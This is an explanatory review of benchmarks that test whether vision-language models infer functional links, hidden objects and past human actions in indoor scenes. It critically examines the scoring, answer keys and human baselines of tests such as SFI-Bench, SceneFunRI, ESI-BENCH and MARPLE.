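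The verdicts are harder to interpret than the factual answers, because people disagree about what counts as an adequate photograph. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.61 and a single person 0.59 when measured against a program tuned to the majority view of six raters, on a scale (F1) that penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. These similar scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra sees the scene as well as a person does. Perrault and colleagues also compared rendered scenes with real photographs on three questions: reading a tape measure, naming the visible side of a car and rating damage. Models that did well on the rendered scenes tended to do well on the photographs. The poor results on bolts, wires and leaning tapes have not yet been checked against real photographs.

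### What controls what

An object's state often depends on something elsewhere in the room. *MomaGraph* (2025), which trains models to plan household tasks, defines a functional relationship as one object's ability to change the state of another. For example, a switch can turn on a ceiling light, and a socket can power a laptop.

A map of the room alone usually can't show these links, such as which lamp a switch controls. *Functional-SLAM* (2026), a method for building maps that include them, notes that closeness and overlap don't reliably indicate a link when the two objects are apart. The method keeps a probability for every candidate pair and adds a link only after one pair has had steady support over many video frames. If two lamps remain equally plausible for a switch, it adds neither link.

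*FunFact* (2026) begins with general knowledge instead. A language model takes a list of the objects in the room, proposes links such as "remote control operates TV", and rates its confidence in each. It also marks whether each link is exclusive and whether it works only at close range. Exclusive links allow reasoning by elimination. Suppose a living room has a television, a soundbar and two remotes, each for a different device. If one remote carries the soundbar's logo, the other must belong to the television, even if it has no logo and is lying next to the soundbar.

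The main test of such inferences in VLMs is SFI-Bench, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*. It has 1,555 four-option questions about 134 videos of real indoor scenes. Three of its six tasks are about what objects do.

**Functional association** asks which objects work together. In one question, the model has to say where to find the device that controls the large appliance on the cabinet by the fireplace. The appliance is a television, and the answer is the piece of furniture in the middle of the room, a coffee table with several remotes on it. The two objects often never appear in the same frame, so the model has to remember one while it looks for the other. (A remote under a cushion would pose the further problem of objects hidden from view.)

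**Operation planning** questions are about how to use a device in the video, and answering them can require the device's manual. For example, a question might be how to start the cleaning cycle on the coffee machine by the sink.

**Troubleshooting** questions are about why a device isn't working and what to do about it. For the same coffee machine, a question might describe a blinking light and ask for the likely cause.

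| Model | Functional association | Operation planning | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 76.2% | 65.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.3% | 77.7% | 66.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 60.1% | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.5% | 53.0% | 58.1% |

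The GPT and Gemini models could search the web in the last two tasks, and the two open-weight models at the bottom could not. Zhang and colleagues presented the benchmark in June 2026. They say they ran the commercial models in September 2025, but the newest ones, such as GPT-5.4, can't have been run then. The best score on functional association is about two thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but Zhang and colleagues give no human baseline.

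### Is the layout the problem, or the manual?

A model can fail an SFI-Bench question because it did not work out how things in the room are related or because it does not know the device. The scores suggest these are fairly separate weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the best score of any model on operation planning but one of the worst among the commercial models on functional association.

Functional association requires little knowledge of particular devices, so its errors are better evidence of how models use the scene. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on this task and 90 from the three spatial tasks. Some came from failing to recognize an object. Others came from what they call affordance overgeneralization, where the model relies on what is usually true without checking the room. For instance, it may link any remote it sees to the television. In a room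 with one remote and one television, this gives the right answer almost regardless of the layout.

Another of their experiments suggests that many of the questions are like this. They replaced the video with a description of the objects and their arrangement that GPT-5 had written. GPT-5's scores on the two tasks about routes and room layout fell from 83.0% to 51.6% and from 81.5% to 55.4%, but its score on functional association fell only from 75.3% to 67.6%. A description that mentions a television and a remote on the coffee table is apparently enough for most of these questions. A stricter test would use rooms with several remotes and several devices, which the model could match only by brand, position or elimination.

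The answer key may also contain errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the descriptions used to generate the questions, and at least one annotator checked each question. Annotators then rechecked the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had answered wrongly, so this second check would have missed any error in the key that matched both models' answers. The instructions for generating functional association questions call for a link such as one object controlling or powering another, but they include a doubtful example in which a filing cabinet is the object that "works with" an office chair, though neither controls or powers the other.

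For the other two tasks, comparing scores with and without web search gives a rough measure of missing knowledge. GPT-5's score changed by up to 8%. With little reasoning, GPT-5 did worse on troubleshooting with search than without it, presumably because it could not pick out the useful results. LLaVA-OneVision-72B without search scored higher on troubleshooting than GPT-5 with search. These differences may be partly luck. Nearly all the published troubleshooting scores are whole multiples of 1/86, which suggests that the task has only 86 questions. With that few questions, a score near 60% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

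Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL without web access, each in an ordinary version and one trained to reason at length. At every size, the reasoning version did better on functional association, by 0.4 to 5.4 points, and worse on operation planning, by 1.7 to 14.2 points. One explanation is that extra reasoning helps a model combine clues from the room but can't supply a fact about a coffee machine that the model never learned, and may lead it to abandon a good first guess.

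In the troubleshooting questions, the fault is probably only described in the text, because the videos are ordinary room scans that other researchers recorded for other purposes. The answers come from manuals. The video can show which machine the question is about, but not why it stopped working. Troubleshooting seems closest to the question of whether the laptop is charging, since both require reasoning from evidence to a cause, but for the laptop a model has to find the cause in the scene itself, by following a cable to a socket or noticing that a wall switch is off.

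A cleaner experiment would use real faults in real rooms, such as a lamp with its plug visible on the floor, and give the model the relevant manual page in half of the trials. If the model identified the fault only when it had the page, it had lacked knowledge of the device. If it had the page and still gave the bulb as the cause, it had failed to use the layout.

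## Can models work out what is behind, inside or outside the view?

The socket for the laptop is probably behind the desk, out of view in the photograph. A viewer can still infer roughly where it is, because the cable drops behind the desk at a particular spot and the socket is more likely to be near there than at the far end of the wall. This inference combines what the picture shows about depth and size with general knowledge of where things go, and a model can fail at either.

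*SPHERE* (Zhang, Ng and colleagues, 2024), an early test, includes 200 questions about what could be hidden in photographs of everyday scenes. One photograph shows a fire hydrant and a tree, and the question is which of them a child could be hiding behind. The answer is the tree, even if no child was there, because only its trunk is wide enough. People got 87.0% right, GPT-4o 66.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 48.0%. Guessing would get 50%.

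Each question has a companion about something visible, such as whether the hydrant or the trunk is thicker. When Zhang and colleagues added the companion question and its answer to the prompt, all 20 models improved, so some of the errors came from misjudging visible sizes. But GPT-4o reached only 72.0% even with this help, which suggests that it is also weak at the inference itself.

Counting tasks show a similar mixture. In the *CAPTURe* test, Pothiraj and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the objects in a regular pattern that was partly hidden. Models did better when the prompt gave the positions of the hidden objects, so occlusion caused some of the errors and plain miscounting caused others.

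### Taking away the object in front

In May 2026, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma ran a much larger test, reported in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* They wrote 3,034 questions about images of cluttered indoor scenes and gave them to six models with reasoning switched on. Trained annotators graded all 18,204 answers. Three of the six tasks are about occlusion, one is about reflections, and two are about rearranging visible objects.

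| What the model has to do | Questions | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say which partly blocked objects would become fully visible if a given object were removed | 602 | 44.4% | 23.0% | 14.9% |
| Find the fewest objects to remove so that a given object becomes fully visible | 330 | 44.2% | 24.2% | 8.8% |
| Say what would be visible through a given object if it were transparent | 900 | 43.5% | 24.1% | 6.4% |
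| List the objects whose reflections are visible | 300 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Put four objects in a stated order by swapping one pair | 602 | 96.5% | 92.5% | 67.6% |
| Put four objects in a stated order with one or more swaps | 300 | 90.0% | 77.3% | 53.3% |

The six models scored 6% to 45% on occlusion, at most 7% on reflections, and 53% to 97% on rearrangement. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that models detect what a scene contains but not where its parts are in three dimensions. They argue that the wording of the questions can't explain the results, because most models scored similarly on three quite different ways of asking about occlusion.

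They also argue that larger models don't solve the problem, citing the removal task, where the largest Qwen model beat the smallest by only eight points. But on the other two occlusion tasks, the largest Qwen model scored about four times as high as the smallest, with 35.8% on finding the fewest removals and 24.8% on transparency. It also belongs to a newer generation, so either size or better training may have helped.

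### How much of the gap comes from the test?

Scoring is much harsher on the occlusion tasks than on the swaps, because an answer earns credit only if it names every correct object and no others. Gemini 3.1 scored 44%, which is what a model would score if each question took three separate judgments and it got each one right 76% of the time (0.76³). The task about the fewest removals is stricter still, because the graders also required the objects in the right order, although the prompt asked only for a list.

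In a one-swap question, by contrast, only one pair of the four named objects can be swapped to produce the stated order. A model can find that pair without considering depth, by reading the objects from left to right and comparing their order with the stated one. The prompt also includes a rule that nothing may collide. Models rarely proposed a swap that would cause a collision, and Maheshwari and colleagues take this as evidence that the models judge the volumes of visible objects correctly. But a model that only compared the two orders would also avoid collisions, because the correct swap never causes one.

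The reflection scores are even harder to interpret. Each image began as seven objects reflected in a shiny surface. Annotators then erased two of the reflections in Photoshop, and the correct answer lists the five objects that still have one. Someone who reasoned from the layout would expect all seven to have reflections and would get every question wrong. A person who knew that two were missing and guessed which would be right once in 21 tries (4.8%). The task shows that models assume reflections without checking for them. In one example, the model reasoned that a metal table is reflective and listed everything on it. This error shows that the model didn't look closely, but not whether it can trace a reflection back to its source.

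A deeper problem with the answer key is that an image generator, Nano Banana 2, made all the pictures, so there are no real objects behind the visible ones. Suppose a vase hides the lower half of a lamp. Removing the vase would make the lamp fully visible only if no other object, such as a low bowl completely hidden by the vase, also blocked it. Someone could check this in a real room, but a generated image has nothing behind the vase to check, so the annotators had to judge from what they could see. The removal task also asks specifically about partly blocked objects, so it tests whether a model can order visible objects by depth more than whether it can infer an unseen one.

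Maheshwari and colleagues argue that if flaws in the generated images were confusing the models, the flaws would have to worsen answers about occlusion without affecting answers about swaps. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the images are badly drawn, but it doesn't address the strict scoring or the uncertain key. Scores from people taking the same test would help with both. The annotators spent about half an hour on each question, writing the key and grading the answers, but nobody measured how often another person's list would match theirs. The June 2026 revision still describes a test on real photographs as planned, and no one else seems to have published one.

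Maheshwari and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a related model with extra training for robots, on 200 of the occlusion and reflection questions. It got 14% right, and they conclude that this training does not close the gap. However, they had picked only questions that Gemini 3.1 had failed, so the result doesn't show whether the robotics model would do better or worse than Gemini 3.1 on the full set.

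Better evidence for their main claim comes from scans of real rooms. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, published in October 2026, a program checks lines of sight through the scanned room before and after deleting an object. Qwen3.7-Plus correctly answered 79.2% of the questions about the room as it was, and 51.4% of those where it had to imagine an object gone. Random guessing would score 29.9% and 38.0%, so the scores corrected for guessing are 0.70 and 0.22. Invented scenes and lists that must match exactly played no part in this drop, which suggests that the weakness is real in at least one newer model.

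Simulated rooms offer even more control. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) places an object on the line between the camera and a target and computes what fraction of the target remains visible. Researchers can then compare a model's answers at different degrees of occlusion, knowing that the target is behind the object every time.

### Looking for the fault inside one model

Maheshwari and colleagues also examined the inner workings of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 163 occlusion questions it had answered wrongly. This model's vision encoder divides the picture into small patches, and a component called a merger then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, the unit the language model receives.

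Their first measurement concerns attention, the weight that the language model gives to each visual token as it produces an answer. They divided the picture into the object named in the question (T), the nearby area at the right depth to contain the answer (D), and everything else (I). For a question about removing a vase, D would be the area around the vase that is farther from the camera. Their measure is the share of attention that goes to D:

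A<sub>D</sub> / (A<sub>T</sub> + A<sub>D</sub> + A<sub>I</sub>)

Here A<sub>D</sub> is the total attention on the tokens in D, and the other terms are defined in the same way. D received less than 5% of the attention, and the rest of the picture received about 80%. Maheshwari and colleagues describe this as well below chance and classify all 163 failures as cases of dispersed attention.

Their chance level in this comparison is one third, which would be right only if the three regions were the same size. By their own formula, chance is the share of the tokens that lie in D. If D holds 4 of 100 tokens, a model that spread its attention evenly would give it 4%, and most of the attention would go to the rest of the picture because it is the largest region. They classified each failure by the region with the most attention, so the label "dispersed" was almost guaranteed. They show some correct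 answers where attention was concentrated on the right area, but they give no average for correct answers to compare with the failures.

The second experiment uses activation patching, a way of testing which parts of a network an answer depends on. It has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the token it rates most likely.
2. Replace part of the picture, such as the patches showing the named object, with random noise and record how far that probability falls.
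3. Run the noisy version again, but put back the values from the normal run at one point in the network.

The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

(p<sub>restored</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>) / (p<sub>normal</sub> − p<sub>noisy</sub>)

If the probability was 0.6 in the normal run, 0.2 with noise and 0.3 after the repair, the repair restored 0.1 of the 0.4 lost, so the recovery score is 0.25. Maheshwari and colleagues found scores near 1 throughout the vision encoder, between 0.15 and 0.30 at the mergers, and 1 again at the first layer of the language model. They conclude that spatial information becomes inaccessible when the mergers compress the patches.

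This doesn't follow from the scores. The values restored at the first language layer came from a normal run, so they had already passed through the mergers. If merging had destroyed the information needed for the answer, restoring those values could not have brought it back. The dip may have a simpler cause. Qwen3-VL has four mergers that feed the language model by separate routes, so repairing one leaves noise coming through the others. Repairing all four at once would test this.

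The answers in this experiment were also wrong, so full recovery means that the model returned to its original mistake. The experiment shows that the mistake depended more on the named object than on the area behind it, but it can't show where the correct depth order was lost. Other studies of models' internal representations have tried to find that out more directly.

### Finding a socket that the camera cannot see

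A robot unplugging a lamp needs to know where to reach, even if furniture hides the socket. *SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 855 tasks built from 3D scans of real rooms. The model receives one image and an instruction, such as "Unplug the lamp on the side table", and has to draw a box around where the hidden socket or handle should be.

The correct answers come from the scans. Chen and colleagues chose video frames in which the object was entirely within the picture but completely hidden by other surfaces. People then removed duplicates and tasks with several plausible locations, which left 855 of the original 1,232 tasks.

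A box counts as correct if it contains the entire target and covers less than a quarter of the picture. In May 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was correct on 15.2% of the tasks, and people were correct on 66.4%. Chen and colleagues give no chance level, but it can be roughly estimated. If small targets were spread evenly over the pictures, a box covering almost a quarter of the picture would contain almost a quarter of them wherever it was placed, which would beat every model in the main comparison. The models probably drew tight boxes, as they would around a visible object, while people probably marked a larger area to search.

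For this reason, the second measure is more informative. It averages the distance between the corners of the model's box and the matching corners of the true one, on a scale where the picture is 100 wide and 100 high. Lower scores are better, and an oversized box raises the score. People averaged 13.4 and Gemini 3 Flash 28.7. Always pointing at the center of the picture would score about 38 if the targets were spread evenly, and three of the five Qwen3.5 models were within two points of that. Gemini 3 Flash therefore used the scene to some extent, though far less well than people did.

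The two measures together also help explain the effects of different prompts. When the prompt told Gemini 3 Flash to ignore visible objects and consider only hidden regions, its share of correct boxes rose from 15.2% to 25.0%, but its distance from the target grew from 28.7 to 31.9. Larger boxes would produce this pattern even if the model had no better idea of where the target was. Adding common knowledge to the prompt, such as that sockets are often in corners or behind furniture, lowered the share of correct boxes to 5.3% but hardly changed the distance.

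Some mistakes suggest that models favor visible objects. When asked to find a hidden socket, two Qwen models marked a visible switch nearby. When asked to close a door, several models marked the area near the door frame but at the wrong height for the hidden handle.

Gemini 3 Flash got closer to the target by ruling places out than by drawing a box directly. Chen and colleagues split the picture in half, asked the model which half was less likely to contain the target, and discarded that half. They then split the remaining half in the other direction and repeated the process. After the fourth round, when a sixteenth of the picture was left, the distance to the target fell below the 28.7 the model had reached by drawing a box.

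One likely reason is that each round asks the model to compare two marked areas, and it can do this from what is visible in them. For example, a lamp's socket is unlikely to be in the half that shows the ceiling. The model also never has to turn a description into coordinates. Chen and colleagues suspect that this step causes many of the errors, because a model can describe the right place in words and still draw the box somewhere else.

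Part of the improvement is automatic, because the corners of a large box are far from those of a small target and move closer as the box shrinks. If targets were evenly spread, discarding halves at random would reduce the distance from about 77 to about 52. A result below 28.7 therefore reflects knowledge of the scene. However, one wrong choice removes the target permanently. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time would keep the target in its box through four rounds in only 66% of cases. Chen and colleagues tried the method on one model and did not report how often the final box contained the target. They found that the model kept discarding areas when it should have stopped.

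### Moving to get a better view

A person looking for the laptop's socket would walk around the desk. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) lets models do the same in a simulator of furnished buildings. In each of its 3,081 tasks, the model starts where it cannot see enough to answer and has up to 30 steps in which to move, turn, pick things up or pour them out. The correct answers come from the simulator's record of the scene.

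Hong and colleagues compared this active condition with several passive ones. In one, the model gets only the view from the starting position. In another, which they call the oracle condition, it gets the views along a route known to reveal the answer. If a model fails when it explores but succeeds with the oracle's views, it can interpret the evidence but did not find it. People took the same tests with the same controls.

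| Example of the task | Gemini 3.1, one view | Gemini 3.1, exploring | Gemini 3.1, oracle | People, one view | People, exploring | People, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a golf club or an umbrella behind the wall? | 30.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% | 37.9% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Is the object inside the glass? | 44.0% | 52.3% | 88.0% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| How many objects are in the microwave? | 2.5% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 77.5% |
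| What room is behind the wall? | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| Which of three snacks appears in the mirror? | 37.5% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 85.2% | 89.8% | 92.0% |

With a single view, people did about as badly as Gemini 3.1 on most of these tasks. Annotators had deliberately removed any task that could be solved from the starting view, so a low score in this condition isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Maheshwari and colleagues' results need a human baseline for the same reason, since a score of 30% from one fixed view can mean either that the model is weak or that the view doesn't show enough to answer.

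More pictures alone did not help. When Hong and colleagues provided 30 views along a random route, Gemini 3.1 scored 32.6% on the question of what is behind the wall, and people scored 34.7%. Choosing the right view did help. With the oracle's views, Gemini 3.1 made about 60% fewer errors on this task than when exploring, and GPT-5 made about three quarters fewer, raising its score from 47.4% to 86.3%. The oracle's views also cut Gemini 3.1's errors by three quarters for objects in a glass and by just under half for objects in an enclosed space such as a microwave, though the figure for enclosed spaces seems to rest on only 40 tasks.

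Poor views explain much less of the failure on the last two rows. Gemini 3.1 struggled to tell which room lies beyond a wall even with the oracle's views, and people had trouble too. With mirrors, the oracle's views made no difference to Gemini 3.1's score, while people scored about 90% in every condition. Across all the mirror tasks, Gemini 3.1 averaged 47.2% with one view, the same score that was possible from the wording of the question alone. Hong and colleagues found that models reported nonexistent objects in mirrors or matched a reflection to the wrong object. These results are stronger evidence of a weakness with reflections than Maheshwari and colleagues' edited images, because the reflections obey the laws of optics and people could interpret them.

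A good oracle score, however, doesn't show that a model can infer what is hidden, because the model has already seen behind the wall when it answers. It has to make inferences when it explores, to work out which view would distinguish a golf club from an umbrella. A 3D map of the scene can help with this only if it is accurate. When Hong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 a map that software had reconstructed from its views, the model's exploration score on objects behind a wall fell from 70.5% to 53.7%. With a perfect map from the simulator, the score was 72.6%.

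People also gathered more views than models did before answering, and looked for ones that could prove them wrong. Models tended to answer after a few steps with high confidence, and often kept moving in the same direction. In one task, a model had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It first guessed a cupboard, then moved back and to the left, saw nothing that contradicted the guess, and gave that wrong answer with more confidence.

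## Can models infer what people did, or could do, from the state of a room?

A robot can go round a wall to see what is behind it, but if someone pushed a chair away from a desk an hour ago, it has to infer why from what the person left behind. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives the example of an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-filled crossword and a cellphone. A visitor would probably conclude that the receptionist is restless and has little to do, and will be back soon because people rarely leave a phone unattended for long.

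Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) reviewed research on how people infer what someone did from the state of a room. In their account, people have to notice that someone was there, work out what that person did, and explain why. Young children can do this in simple cases. From a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed, they can infer whether someone was searching for something and how sure that person was of where to find it.

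### How people reconstruct an event

Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested 40 adults on much barer scenes. Each participant saw 23 floor plans of rooms measuring seven squares by seven. Each room had possible goals in three corners and up to three doors, and some had inner walls. A small pile of cookie crumbs was the only sign that anyone had been there. Participants used sliders to say which corner the person had been heading for and, when there was more than one door, which door they had come through.

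The researchers compared these answers with a mathematical model based on Bayes' rule:

P(activity | scene) ∝ P(scene | activity) × P(activity)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the activity was before anyone looked at the room. The term before it measures how well the activity explains the arrangement. The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. To find how well an activity explains the crumbs, the model considers every path t that the person might have taken:

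P(scene | activity) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(scene | t) × P(t | activity)

P(t | activity) is high for short paths to the goal and close to zero for detours. P(scene | t) is zero if the path misses the crumbs. If the path crosses them, P(scene | t) is 1 divided by the length of the path, because the person could have dropped the crumbs at any point along it.

Suppose there is one door, and every short route to corner A is 6 squares long and crosses the square with the crumbs. The short routes to corner C are 10 squares long, and half of them cross that square, but none of the short routes to corner B do. The probability of crumbs on that square is 1/6 (0.167) if the person was going to A, and 1/2 × 1/10 (0.05) if the person was going to C. With equal priors, the probability that the person was going to A is 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.05), or 77%, and the probability for C is 23%.

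In a real office the priors are rarely equal. Suppose we see the desk with the pushed-back chair, half-full mug and closed laptop in the early evening, when 60% of people away from their desks have gone home. The 60%, like the other figures here, is invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of this arrangement | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short break | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 91% |
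| Gone home | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 9% |

The arrangement outweighs the prior because people going home seldom leave a desk like this. If the chair were tucked in and the mug empty, the probability of the arrangement might be 0.02 if the person were on a short break and 0.10 if they had gone home. Multiplying these by the priors would give 0.008 and 0.060, and the probability of a short break would drop to 12%, even though the desk would hold the same objects.

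People's answers about the crumbs had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. People were also unsure in the cases where the model's answers were uncertain. Lopez-Brau and colleagues checked whether people might be using a simpler method, such as picking the corner nearest to the crumbs. They fitted a statistical formula to people's answers, using only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors. The formula's correlation with people's answers about the goal was 0.49.

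In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in these drawings predicted the first group's slider answers well (a correlation of 0.89), which supports the idea that people answer by reconstructing the event. In a third experiment, people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two visitors had been in the room. The model fitted these judgments less well (0.76), but the formula based on distances fitted much worse (0.19).

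These correlations measure agreement with the model rather than accuracy. The task was also unusually simple because participants had learned in advance that the visitor was equally likely to use any door and would go straight to one goal, as the model assumes. In a real room, viewers have to draw their priors from experience, and people don't always go straight to one goal.

The calculation may be light enough to do at a glance. The original method generated over 300,000 random paths per goal and discarded those that missed the observed spot. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) got comparable results from about 10. Their method starts at the observed spot and extends paths backwards to where the person could have come from and forwards to the goal, so every path fits the evidence. Their pictures show the person partway along the route instead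 of crumbs, but the same method should work for crumbs and other traces.

Reconstructing what people did also depends on knowing which actions leave traces. *What happened here?* (Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2021), cited by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, is about how children understand this. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, while lifting one with a few large rocks in it may leave nothing, so a clean table is evidence against the first action but not the second.

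People don't always go through these steps. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that someone who has worked out why a small item is on a seat can remember that it means "taken" and skip the reasoning next time. People also call the owner of a messy room disorganized without picturing how each thing got there. A VLM that has learned such associations in training could answer many everyday questions correctly without reconstructing what happened, so a test needs arrangements for which no such association exists.

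### Who took the snack?

*Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024) came close to such a test. It showed viewers floor plans of a home with two residents, before and after one of them fetched a snack from the fridge or watched television and then returned to their starting place. The evidence might be crumbs on the floor, a door left open or a moved remote control. In other versions, viewers heard the sounds of the event, such as footsteps and the fridge door, with or without seeing the second picture.

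There were 20 scenarios, and 30 people answered each version by moving a slider between the two residents. A score of 100 means complete confidence in the right resident, 0 means complete confidence in the wrong one, and 50 means the slider was left in the middle. GPT-4V saw the same pictures as the people. GPT-4 instead got a text list of the rooms and objects with their positions. Both models received the sounds as written words.

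| | Picture or sound alone | Picture and sound together |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4, from text | 60.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4V, from pictures | 49.4 | 51.2 |

GPT-4V did well in a scenario where crumbs near one resident made the answer obvious, so it could sometimes use physical traces. Across the full set of scenarios, however, it did no better on average than someone who never moved the slider.

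People's scores look low partly because Wu and colleagues deliberately made some of the evidence uninformative. In one scenario, the two pictures gave no clue, and only the long series of footsteps pointed to the resident who was farther away. Someone who saw only the pictures would have done best to leave the slider in the middle, for a score of 50.

Unlike the Brier score, this measure also rewards overconfidence. If the evidence makes one resident 70% likely to be the culprit, setting the slider at 70 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58, while setting it at 100 gives 70. GPT-4 could therefore match people's average score without reasoning as well. It seems to have reasoned differently from people, since its scores on individual trials had a correlation of only 0.37 with theirs. The correlation was 0.17 for GPT-4V and 0.87 for a program that simulated each resident's possible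 routes and kept those that fitted the evidence. For pictures alone, the program's correlation was 0.96.

Many of the same researchers built a larger test, *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, October 2024). The viewer again has to work out which of two simulated residents did something, such as turning on the laundry, but this time watches a replay of both residents that stops before the event. The goal is to identify the right resident as early as possible. The test is therefore mostly about predicting what visible people will do next, though the state of the home provides some of the clues.

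Two human experts reached 80% accuracy after seeing 48% of the replay on average, while GPT-4 needed 95%. The comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the experts watched the replay from the beginning and GPT-4 got only a written description of the latest two moments. That description couldn't show, for instance, that a resident had been walking steadily towards the laundry room.

GPT-4 didn't reliably identify who had turned on the shower or the laundry, even at the end. Its written reasoning focused on changes in the residents, such as where they stood and what they carried. In the other three scenarios, the culprit ended up holding something. A running shower changes the home but not how the resident looks, so a model that attends mainly to people will miss it. Such a model would have even less evidence to use in an empty room.

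Jin and colleagues also tested programs that had learned the residents' habits from thousands of earlier runs and simulated what each would do next. With pictures alone, the best of these needed 85% of the replay in homes it had trained on and 92% in new ones. With sounds and the residents' announcements of what they were about to do as well, the best needed only 58% and 81%. Halfway through one replay, both residents were standing next to a light that was on, so the scene did not settle which of them would pick up a plant. The simulation was 90% accurate at this point because it had learned that turning on the light came before picking up the plant. In terms of Bayes' rule, the answer came mostly from prior knowledge of the residents and little from the layout.

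GPT-4 and GPT-4V are very old by the standards of December 2026, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. Some developers now put the model inside a larger system that reconstructs events. *VeriScene* (2026), for example, is an agent that drafts an account of a crime from the legal evidence, looks for evidence that the draft leaves out, and uses a simulation to test whether the events are physically possible. Its designers expect this repeated checking to matter more than the size of the model. Much of the legal evidence is testimony, however, which a robot looking at a desk doesn't have.

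### Past actions with the person still in view

Researchers have also asked for such explanations of real photographs. Sherlock (2022) collected conclusions that people drew from clues in pictures, and NL-Eye (2024) asked models which of two pictures was a more plausible match for a first one. Black Swan used videos of mishaps and found that models trailed people by up to 32%.

*Inferring Past Human Actions in Homes with Abductive Reasoning* (Tan, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) has models choose from a fixed list of 157 actions, such as "opening a closet". Given one frame from a video of someone at home, the model must identify which of these actions the person has performed. In other versions of the task, it must put the actions in order or answer yes or no about a single action. The videos come from an existing collection in which annotators marked when each action started and ended, so the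 answer key is the list of actions up to that frame.

Tan and colleagues motivate the task with a rescue robot that enters an elderly person's house, finds nobody, notices that the back door is open and goes to look in the garden. Their data test an easier task because the person is still in the frame. The methods they developed use pairs such as "person and glass" or "person and closet". The answer key also includes actions happening in the frame, so a model that recognizes someone drinking from a glass gets credit for the drinking and can then guess that the person picked up the glass earlier.

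The main measure is the share of true actions that appear among a model's ten highest-ranked guesses. Frames have about nine true actions on average, but some have up to 26, so even a perfect model would score less than 100%.

| Method | What it works from | True actions found |
|---|---|---|
| People | The image | 80.6% |
| BiGED | The image and the correct object names | 60.6% |
| Counting rule | The correct object names alone | 48.9% |
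| BiGED | The image and object names from a detector | 43.6% |
| CLIP with a trained classifier | The image | 40.2% |
| ViLA, trained on the task | The image | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | A written list of how the person relates to each object | 25.2% |
| CLIP without extra training | The image | 21.9% |

Tan and colleagues designed the BiGED network for this task. It combines the person's appearance with that of each object and lets the pairs influence one another. ViLA is the only model in the table that takes a picture and writes an answer as present-day VLMs do, and it is old.

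The counting rule uses only the set of objects in the frame, not the image itself, as Tan and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper. It finds training frames with the same set and predicts the actions that were most common in them. If the objects are a sofa and a glass, it makes the same prediction whether the glass is in the person's hand or on the floor behind the sofa. It still beat every method in the table that didn't have the correct object names.

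Tan and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained several networks with the image alone, the object names alone, and both, and scored how well each network ranked the true actions above the false ones. One network scored 22.2 with the image, 33.0 with the names and 35.6 with both, so adding the image to the names raised its score by less than three points. BiGED gained more from the image, rising from 30.3 with the names to 35.8 with both, but it still reached most of that score with the names alone.

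People score 20 points higher than the best method, which suggests that the images contain information the networks miss. Some of that information could be layout, such as an open closet door behind the person. People could also be better at understanding what the person is doing at that moment, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

Another weakness of the answer key is that it includes only actions that happened during the video. If someone opened a window before the camera started, a model that correctly inferred this from the open window would waste one of its ten guesses, because the answer would be marked wrong.

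### What could someone do here?

Other tests cover what people could do in a room rather than what they did there. *Reasoning over Video* (Bang and Song, March 2026) presents VAEX-Bench, which has 300 questions about 10 videos. Each video is a tour of about 37 seconds through six or seven rooms of a computer-generated building. In one of the benchmark's ten tasks, the model must identify an activity that is possible in a particular room. If the question is about the third room on the tour, the model has to recall which room came third and what was in it.

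People answered 89.3% of these questions correctly, and guessing would score 30.7%. Bang and Song ran each model five times per question, both with and without answer options.

| Model | With options | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.0% | 35.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.7% | 36.0% |

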